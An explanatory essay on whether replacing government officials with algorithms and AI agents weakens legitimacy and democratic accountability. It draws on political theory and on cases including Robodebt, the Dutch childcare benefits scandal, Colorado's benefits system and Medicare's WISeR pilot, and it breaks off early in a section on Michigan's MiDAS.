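# Legitimacy and accountability when algorithms replace government officials

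## What makes a government decision legitimate, and what counts as replacing an official?

Most people deal with the state through decisions about their own case, such as when an agency grants a benefit, refuses a permit or demands money back. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, defines an administrative decision as a legally binding one that determines what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. Officials used to make nearly all of these decisions. Software now prepares many of them and makes some itself, a practice that predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. A 1991 study described partly automated social security in the United Kingdom, and by 2002 the Netherlands was processing minor traffic offences, student grants and student loans with no official involved. Governments automate to save money and time, and to treat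 similar cases the same way.

Whether replacing officials with algorithms makes government less legitimate, or less accountable to voters, depends partly on what "legitimate" and "accountable" mean, and people use both words loosely. An invented case helps to clarify them. Maria is 79 and lives alone. After breaking her hip, she asks her municipality for ten hours a week of help with washing, dressing and meals. The law entitles her to "the help a person needs to live safely at home" but doesn't specify a number of hours, so the municipality has discretion, meaning it can choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. It grants her six hours.

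### Legitimacy

Maria may think six hours is too few and still think the municipality had the right to decide. A body has normative legitimacy if it is entitled to decide and to be obeyed, whatever people think of it. It has perceived legitimacy if people in fact accept its right to decide, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the idea of perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on people's belief in its legitimacy.

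Public approval and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other. Residents may distrust a municipality that acts within its powers and hears everyone fairly, or approve of an official who grants care hours that no law allows. A poll therefore cannot settle the normative question by itself, though it may be relevant. The political theorist David Beetham, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places between the two camps, argued that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from their believing it legitimate. If Maria's neighbours think that nobody should lose care without a hearing, a scheme with no hearings fails by their standards even if they are content with it.

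Legitimacy is also a weaker demand than justice, at least for John Rawls, who thought institutions could be both legitimate and unjust. On that view, the municipality may still have had the right to set the number of hours even if it set the wrong number.

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, looked for arguments strong enough to create a moral duty to obey collective decisions, even for people who dislike them. He found two in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy when they originate in the preferences of the people they bind, and output legitimacy when they serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Maria and her neighbours supply input when they elect the parliament that passes the care law and the council that sets the care budget.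 The scheme has output legitimacy if it keeps frail people safe at home at a cost the town can afford.

Neither idea covers what happened to Maria's file between the election and the letter. The vocabulary came from the political scientist David Easton, who in 1965 described citizens' demands and support as inputs to a political system and government decisions as its outputs, but said little about what happens in between. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, addressed that stage with throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge that quality by how accountable the decision-makers are and by how transparent, inclusive and open the process is.

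They also report that procedure works differently from participation and results. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. Good procedure cannot make up for a failure in either, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both. A courteous hearing would not rescue a care scheme that leaves people unwashed, whereas a lost file or a refusal without reasons can discredit a scheme that works.

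Scholars draw the lines between these categories differently. Scharpf counted independent courts and the accountability of office-holders as output safeguards, because they stop governments from abusing their powers. Schmidt moved accountability into throughput. Her classification suits individual decisions better, because Maria's appeal can go badly wrong even when the policy succeeds overall.

Scharpf and Schmidt both wrote largely about the European Union, and the phrase "democratic deficit" comes from the same debate. It describes a gap between where institutions exercise public power and where voters and their representatives can control it. The earliest recorded use is probably a manifesto that the Young European Federalists adopted in Berlin in 1977, according to Federal Union's *The first use of the term “democratic deficit”*. Others have credited David Marquand, who published a book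 on the European Parliament in 1979, but he wrote on openDemocracy that he did not think he had coined the phrase and could not remember where he had found it.

The manifesto first described people in the dole queue, in schools and along the routes of planned highways fighting decisions in which they had had no part, and it called the national state a "highly centralised huge bureaucratic complex". It then turned to the powers that national ministers exercised together at the European level. Applying the phrase to a welfare agency and its software therefore departs less from its original use than one might expect.

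### Accountability and the chain of delegation

"Accountable" often means little more than "good". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so that researchers can check whether it exists in a given place. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

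Each part of the definition excludes something. A press release is addressed to nobody in particular, so it has no forum. Consultation before a decision gives people influence, but it doesn't involve judging what an official has done. A minister who only gives orders to an agency controls it without anyone having to justify anything. Transparency is not enough either. If Maria's municipality published the code of a program that sets care hours, it would be transparent, but it would be accountable only when a court or an auditor could question someone about the code and the answers could have consequences.

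Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes it, separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" with ombudsmen in mind, since in many countries they cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, and so does a forum's power to block or amend a decision. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

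Public bodies face several forums at once, and Bovens lists five kinds. In Maria's case, the municipal council is a political forum, the administrative court is a legal one, and the ombudsman is an administrative one. If the person who assessed her is a nurse, a disciplinary tribunal can act as a professional forum. Patients' associations are a social forum, although Bovens doubts such groups always qualify, since they often lack the power to judge or impose consequences.

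Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed parliamentary government as a series of delegations, in which one party hands a task to another and must then make sure it is done. A 2003 book of the same title compared four steps across 17 West European countries: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Many ministers delegate further, to agencies that stand at some distance from the ministry. Political accountability runs back along the same links, with the official answering to the agency's management, the agency to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters on election day.

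Bovens points out that everyone in the middle of this chain is both a forum for those below and an actor towards those above. Voters are at one end and answer to nobody. At the other end is the official who decides Maria's claim, who has nobody further down to question. Software enters the chain at the official's end, or just beyond it.

Even without software, a forum may struggle to identify the right actor, because many people contribute to policies and decisions. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to address it. A court can hold the organisation responsible. Parliament can blame the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally. A forum can hold every member responsible for the organisation's conduct as a whole, which is rarely fair, or it can try to work out what each individual contributed, which is fairer but much harder.

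### How much software does, and what kind it is

Roehl treats automation as a continuum. At one end, software gathers information and presents it to an official. Further along, it also suggests a decision. At the other end, it issues the decision without an official taking part.

Decision support means software that scores, ranks or recommends while an official formally decides. Full automation means that software issues the decision without an official considering the case first. Human review, or a "human in the loop", means that a person checks or approves an algorithm's output in an individual case. Statutory definitions vary. Replacement is better understood as a matter of degree. In the strict sense, only full automation replaces an official, but software can take over any part of deciding a claim, including collecting facts, applying rules to them and using discretion where the rules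 give no answer, while an official still signs the decision.

How much work software does is a separate matter from how it works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of system, separating them only where a technical difference changes what a citizen, an official or an auditor can do.

In hand-coded systems, such as the benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California, people write the decision rules directly. An expert can read any single rule, but thousands of interacting rules may be too complex for anyone to understand as a whole. Even a rule that is easy to understand can have unintended effects. For example, a rule that denies a benefit after six months without work may exclude women on maternity leave.

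Statistical prediction replaces written rules with patterns that software derives from past cases. Rystrøm and colleagues call a system glass-box if experts can inspect what it has learned. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, which gives each piece of information a weight that auditors can read. Even experts struggle to inspect what a black-box system, such as a large neural network, has learned, so they have to test its behaviour from outside and explain individual results by approximation. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a regression with thousands of variables is also hard to follow.

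General-purpose systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are black boxes that an outside company has usually trained on broad data before a government adapts them to a task. The agency no longer controls how the model came to behave as it does. One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about local rules. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Public examples are still at an early stage. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, originally a hand-coded chatbot, so that it can query government databases on its own while handling a citizen's question.

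More advanced systems do not necessarily leave less to humans. The Netherlands fully automated its traffic fines long before language models existed, whereas an AI agent may only assemble a file for an official to read.

Researchers disagree about which of the two dimensions matters more. Roehl interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration and found that most of the opportunities and risks they described were tied to the degree of automation rather than to any specific technique. Rystrøm and colleagues think that technique matters a great deal and that researchers neglect it. They reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 31% used one type of system to motivate their work but studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Roehl submitted his article in January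 2022 and agents built on language models began to appear only in 2023.

### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose first that a caseworker, Jonas, handles Maria's claim alone. He visits her, watches her manage the stairs, reads her doctor's letter and learns that her daughter comes at weekends. He decides on six hours. The decision legally belongs to the municipality, but Jonas made it, and he can tell a court what he saw and why the daughter's visits mattered. His account may be incomplete or self-serving, but the court can test it and annul the decision. His manager can discipline him, and the council can hold the politician in charge of care responsible.

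Now suppose Jonas also has a score from a statistical model, trained on the records of earlier clients, which predicts that someone like Maria needs five and a half hours. He still visits her and makes the decision, and he may disregard the score. He can explain why he followed the prediction or departed from it, but only an analyst can explain how the model produced it, and if the model is a black box, even the analyst can only give an approximate explanation. Jonas may face consequences for relying on the score carelessly, and so may the managers who approved it for use. The company that supplied the model is accountable to the municipality under its contract, but it owes Maria no explanation unless a law requires one.

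Under human review, the software works first. It collects Maria's records, calculates six hours and drafts the letter, which then waits in a queue until Jonas, who has not met her, approves or changes it. He formally makes the decision if the letter has no legal force without his approval. How much he decides in practice depends on whether he has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer. He can explain what he checked, but to explain the six hours he has to point to something else, perhaps a coded rule that deducts two hours when a relative lives nearby. A forum that wanted the reasons behind the rule would have to ask whoever wrote it. Jonas could face discipline for approving a plainly wrong letter, and his manager could have to answer for giving him 200 letters a day.

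With full automation, nobody at the municipality considers Maria's case before the letter goes out. The decision is still legally the municipality's. People made the choices that produced it months earlier, when they wrote the rules or selected the training data, and those choices applied to everyone. The municipality can reconstruct an explanation if it has kept the data and the version of the program that ran that day. A court can annul the result and order a new decision, and the council can call the director of care to account, but there is no caseworker to discipline. If Maria objects, an official may reconsider her claim and decide the objection, but the original decision remains fully automated. Before an objection, any control comes from institutional oversight: approval of the system before use, audits, public records and the power to switch it off.

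An AI agent could work in any of the three arrangements that involve software. It might gather records for Jonas or draft the letter he approves. It might also handle the whole claim: writing to Maria's doctor, interpreting the reply, checking whether her daughter lives nearby and issuing the decision. A court examining such a case would need someone who could explain not only the six hours but also what the agent asked, what it left out and why it stopped looking.

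## Where does an official's authority go when software takes over?

Jonas has more power over Maria's care than his rank suggests. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied officials like him, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers often fit this description. A legislature may grant help to people in need, but a welfare worker decides whether a particular applicant is in need. Lipsky argued that these decisions, and the routines officials invent to cope with their workload, become public policy, so that in important ways policy is made "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers" rather than in the legislature.

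When software takes over a caseworker's tasks, other people decide in advance what the caseworker used to decide. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies.

### From the caseworker to the designer

The Dutch state began giving scholarships to gifted students who were poor early in the twentieth century, and its officials had great freedom to judge who was gifted and who was poor. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

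Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. But printing standard letters required standard outcomes, which required a standard way of assessing students and a fixed list of the facts that mattered. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided each case. A person reviewed the decision only if the student objected.

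Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a screen-level bureaucracy when staff still handle files, but through a computer whose forms and decision trees leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless a citizen complains or objects. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process or answer the public's questions. The student-grant agency was moving in this direction by the late 1990s, as students began to enter their own data.

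Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The new law removed a driver's chance of paying less by proving that a road sign had been missing.

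Some of the officials' authority went to parliament. The 1986 law specified in great detail how to assess students, and the traffic law fixed penalties that had depended on an officer's impression of the driver. To that extent automation strengthened democratic control, because it replaced officials' hunches with written rules that elected representatives can debate.

The rest of the officials' authority went to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. They defined vague terms, turned legal text into decision trees and chose which databases to link. The designers of the student-grant software, for example, built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

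Bovens and Zouridis thought computers applied the law more faithfully than caseworkers did, since an expert system is not influenced by seeing who has come by car. They cited research that found better legal quality in decisions that such systems fully supported. Over decades, Dutch law had developed checks on caseworkers, including a superior's signature, a lawyer's review, a formal objection and an appeal to a court, but all of these apply to one decision at a time. Bovens and Zouridis did not think designers were more arbitrary than caseworkers, but they were concerned about who checked the designers and to whom the designers had to answer. The travel-expenses ruling suggests that a court can review a design choice, but only after the agency has applied it and somebody has challenged the result.

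Their argument is based on two agencies and applies only to large ones that process thousands of similar cases. It also works best for laws with an if-then structure, such as a fine for a given speed. It is harder to code a law that sets a goal and leaves an official to weigh the interests involved, such as the one that gives Maria a right to "the help a person needs to live safely at home".

### Rules that no legislature passed

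Maria's municipality might code her entitlement anyway. Suppose its program starts from eight hours a week and deducts two if a relative lives nearby. The law does not mention relatives, so a programmer has to decide what counts as nearby, perhaps 10 kilometres or 15. If Maria's daughter lives 12 kilometres away, Maria gets eight hours under the first limit and six under the second. The choice works like a clause in the law for everyone in town who has a relative between 10 and 15 kilometres away, even if the programmer regards it as a technical detail. Designers must also decide what happens when facts are missing. They may fill a gap with an average, as Australia did with people's incomes in its Robodebt debt-recovery scheme, or leave the case for an official.

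In 2004, soon after Colorado began using a single computer system for all its public benefits, claimants sued over it. The legal scholar Danielle Citron reported in 2008 that the Colorado Benefits Management System was making decisions with more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment, the procedure in which an American agency publishes a proposed rule and the public can respond before it takes effect. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes what some of these rules did. The system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid health cover because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which broke Colorado law. It required caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were beggars, although no law called for the question.

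Agencies often make rules that no legislature has voted on, which is acceptable partly because of notice and comment. In Colorado, the coded rules went through neither a vote nor a public consultation. This may not have been deliberate, since Calo and Citron write that programmers of benefits systems put in wrong rules more often through mistake or inattention than malice. But a caseworker who misremembers the rule on drug convictions harms her own clients, whereas the same mistake in shared software affects every applicant until someone finds it. Correcting the software also helps everyone at once, which is harder to do with hundreds of caseworkers.

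The system has had other problems. According to NCLEJ, an American legal advocacy organisation, the plaintiffs won an injunction in late 2004 that ordered the state to process claims on time and send better notices. GCPI (2026), a poverty research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in food assistance, and that one moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. The policy paper *Reform the CBMS* (2025) cites a 2023 audit which found that more than 85% of the people who lost or failed to get benefits for not supplying information had never learned what information the state wanted. Delays and unclear letters do harm even when every rule is lawful, but paper-based agencies produce them too. The unpublished rules are better evidence that control had moved, because they changed who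 was entitled to what.

### A cut-off is a policy choice

The designers of a statistical model may write no rule about who deserves investigation. The model gives each claim a score, and the agency investigates claims that score above a cutoff, which somebody still has to choose.

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, each from a different person, and 2,000 of the claims are fraudulent. The agency has one model and is considering two cut-offs.

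| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 1,000 | 600 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Innocent people flagged | 4,000 | 900 |

The lower cut-off catches 400 more fraudulent claims but also flags 3,100 more innocent people, nearly eight for each additional fraud caught. The model's predictions cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

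Comparing the financial gains doesn't settle which cut-off is better either. If each fraud caught saves the agency €3,000 and each investigation costs it €200, the lower cut-off saves €3 million and costs €1 million, for a net gain of €2 million. The higher one saves €1.8 million and costs €300,000, for a net gain of €1.5 million. The agency is €500,000 better off with the lower cut-off, but that figure leaves out the harm to innocent claimants, who may wait weeks for a payment or spend days looking for old bank statements. Dividing €500,000 by the 3,100 extra innocent people investigated under the lower cut-off gives about €161 each. Anyone who thinks a wrongful investigation does more harm than that should prefer the higher cut-off.

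The person who chose the cut-off could be a minister who has to defend it in parliament, an analyst who picked the higher one because the investigation team had time for only 1,500 cases, or a supplier whose default setting nobody changed. Investigators with paper files faced the same trade-off, but each followed their own suspicions, so nobody could have written down the overall balance. Software makes it possible to state that balance exactly and put it to a vote, but whether that happens depends on someone outside the technical team knowing that the cut-off exists.

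### What AI agents add

Language models make it easier to automate laws that set goals, because an agent can read a doctor's letter or a daughter's email that would not fit a form. The municipality can tell the agent, in ordinary language, to count regular help from relatives when working out how many hours a person needs, instead of having to turn "safely at home" into a formula.

A member of staff or a contractor writes that instruction. It resembles office guidance, except that the agent applies it to every claim and anyone with access can change it in a minute. It also leaves more to interpretation than a coded rule does. The agent has to decide whether a visit every other Sunday is "regular", and its answer depends partly on how the company that supplied the model trained it. Some of the discretion that Jonas had therefore passes to people at that company who have never heard of the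 town's care scheme and never meant to make policy for it.

The supplier can then change the model. If a new version reads doctors' letters more strictly, Maria's neighbours may get fewer hours even though the law, the budget and the municipality's instructions haven't changed. The municipality could guard against this by running old cases through the new version and comparing the results, if its contract requires notice of updates and lets it keep the old version while it tests. Without such terms, the supplier could change local policy without a decision by anyone in the town hall.

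This gives the supplier power even if it has no interest in how many hours Maria gets. When many agencies rely on models from the same few firms, one update can affect all of them. An agency that has laid off its caseworkers will find it hard to refuse a price rise or a change of terms. The problem is older than AI agents. Calo and Citron describe American agencies adopting systems, often from outside vendors, that even their creators cannot explain. Officials in Arkansas admitted in court that they did not know how their own home-care algorithm worked.

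In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly required the state to replace its benefits technology with separate modules built on published, open standards, in order to "preserve state control of technology direction". Open standards should make it easier to replace one supplier's module with another's. The law also keeps product management under state direction, so that officials decide what the software should do next. This will work only if the state employs people who understand the software well enough to direct it.

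### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

Much of the news about governments and AI in 2026 concerned targets and staffing plans, which do not show how many decisions software has made.

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a target for AI agents to transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the cabinet approved a strategy for this in November, along with FedAI, a shared platform that gives federal agencies access to AI technology. A first group of 17 partners has joined the platform. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees in AI and to cut the time that government operations take by at least half.

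Gokulan gives no figure for decisions that agents already make, and the target is ambiguous, since to "transform" a service could mean that an agent answers questions about permits or that it issues them. Khalil (2026) describes the target somewhat differently in *عمر العلماء*, an article named after the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, and says that agents will provide half of federal services. Al Olama also described a federal "control tower" that records what agents do and how they reach decisions, so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously. This is institutional oversight, but it is internal to the government.

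Hereditary rulers head the UAE's government, so voters there have little control for agents to weaken. The country's plan may show how well agents do administrative work and how dependent a state becomes on its suppliers, but it can show little about how agents affect voters' control in a democracy.

In Britain, the documented change is in staffing. The Department for Business and Trade planned to shrink from 8,000 staff to 6,500 while moving towards digital and AI-enabled services, according to Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers*. The cuts fell heavily on advisers who help small firms export. In *Technology cannot replace trust*, Newman (2026) wrote that only a "skeleton staff" would be left to cover England and accused the department of using technology to justify removing expertise and jobs. As a union official and former trade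 adviser, he has a stake in the dispute, but he does not oppose all use of AI in the civil service.

The budget explains at least part of the restructuring. Civil Service World's *DBT’s plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed ‘irrational’* reported in November 2025 that the department had promised to save 15% of its administration costs by 2029–30. The advisers gave advice and did not rule on anyone's legal rights, so the case is weak evidence that algorithms are taking over government decisions. But it shows that a department can lose human judgement without automating it, by offering less of the service. In July 2026 the government merged the department into a new one for business, innovation, science and trade, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

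In the United States, private companies that use AI are already deciding claims for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Medicare used to pay for most procedures without requiring doctors to ask first. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required advance approval in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators, according to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A doctor who skips the request faces a review before Medicare pays. Technology companies carry out both kinds of check, and the government invited them to use AI.

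The regional contractors that process Medicare claims still formally approve or deny payment, but they have to follow the WISeR companies' findings. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, therefore concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The regional contractors that lost this authority are themselves private insurers, not civil servants. The pilot changed how reviewers are paid as well as the technology. Medicare pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whereas the WISeR companies earn a share of the spending that their refusals prevent.

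CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explains the payment formula in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. For a refused request, the formula starts from average Medicare spending on the procedure in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. A company can earn this money only once per patient and procedure, and only if nobody overturns the refusal. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. These rules do restrain the companies, but a mistaken refusal that no audit catches and nobody contests earns the same as a correct one, so the scheme relies heavily on patients and doctors being willing to contest refusals.

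How well the pilot works is disputed. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal officials say that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. A later batch contains letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three. Another had sent no decision letters at all. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. As Hanson points out, the letters do not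 establish that patients lost care they needed. They also don't show that AI caused the failures, since a company can fall behind on its letters with any technology.

Elected representatives had less say at the start than the law required. GAO found that the health department should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before it began, which would have given members a special procedure for voting it down. The department had treated its notice as guidance and told some members informally. In July, with the pilot under way, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's money, but the bill then stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

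## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong?

The WISeR companies that explained their delays mostly blamed a rushed start, and they may well have been right. When many people contribute to a decision, each can often truthfully blame someone else.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Suppose a court rules that Maria's municipality was wrong to deduct two hours on the grounds that her daughter lives nearby. Four parties then explain their part in the decision, and all of them may be telling the truth. The minister says the law left the number of hours to municipalities. The director of care says she bought a program that other towns already used and that had passed its tests. The supplier says it coded a rule that the municipality's own staff had approved. Jonas, who signed the letter, says he could not change the program and had about two minutes to check its result.

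The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, with ordinary officials in mind. Software complicates it because we usually blame people only if they knew, or should have known, that something was wrong and could have done something about it. Jonas met both conditions when he handled the claim alone. Under automation, the programmer knows the rule about relatives but has never heard of Maria, while Jonas could find out about Maria but may not know the rule. The director could switch the program off but may not know about either the rule or Maria.

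The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described further obstacles in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). People treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer itself, and accept contracts in which suppliers keep ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the plant's controls had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Early accounts blamed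 the operators more than the panel's designers.

Jonas is in a similar position, approving 200 letters a day. His signature makes him the obvious person to discipline, although he had the least influence over the result. In the three failures that follow, however, formal blame seldom stopped with caseworkers, and claimants suffered most of the harm.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services devised Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office recorded earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. Software compared the tax records with what people had reported while on benefits. If the two differed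 and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the software spread the recorded earnings evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

A person might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and earn nothing for 13 fortnights on benefit. Her income for the year would be 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
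|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | 2,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Averaged income per fortnight | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150. She had no income while on benefit, so she was entitled to the full 550. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 850 dollars above the limit each fortnight and should have received 425 dollars less. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of 5,525 dollars, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the half of the year when she was working, but this doesn't offset the debt because she received no benefit then.

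Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed government data for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially unlikely to have such steady earnings, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, and recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

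Before Robodebt, staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The new scheme left recipients to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. According to a 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman report, there had been about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme, and the department forecast about 783,000 for 2016–17. The scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission.

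Several people and bodies could have stopped Robodebt. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the proposal did not fit the law, but the cabinet paper did not mention the need for new legislation. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. The scheme continued despite inquiries by several oversight bodies and many tribunal decisions against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished and applied only to the case being decided. The department did not appeal when it lost, so it avoided a public ruling on the method and kept using it against other people.

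*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview held by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government did not stop raising debts on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, about five years after its own lawyers first warned it.

The Commission then worked out what each person had contributed, which Bovens considers the fairest and hardest way to deal with the problem of many hands. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its budget was about 30 million dollars. No ordinary claimant and few parliamentary committees could carry out an inquiry on this scale.

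Consequences for individuals were slow and mostly mild. The Commission referred people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter, which kept their names from the public. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former department heads but could not punish people who had left, and no one who remained received a sanction harsher than demotion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

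The government announced refunds for claimants in 2020, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added 112 million dollars in compensation, an average of less than 300 dollars a person. The Royal Commission's evidence about what officials had known gave claimants grounds to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars, subject to the court's approval.

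### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and related violations.

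Families lost savings, homes and jobs largely because of the unreasonable rules the tax authority applied after selecting them for a check. Under its all-or-nothing policy, the authority could reclaim a full 12,000 euros from a parent who could not prove that she had paid the last 500 euros of her own share of the childcare bill. It also classed many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, often on thin evidence, and then denied them a normal repayment plan.

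In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman publicly called for compensation for about 230 families in the same affair. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

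*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the December 2020 report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, found that the executive, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The problem of many hands was harder here than in Australia because two of the main forums for correcting the harm had helped cause it. Parliament had passed the strict law, and the highest court had approved its strictest reading.

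The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister afterwards. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state offered each recognised victim at least 30,000 euros. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them, but many were still waiting for a final assessment of their losses. The resignation was visible to voters but did little to speed up the payments.

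### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). One aim was to improve customer service. The system also decided whether people who had received unemployment benefits had committed fraud.

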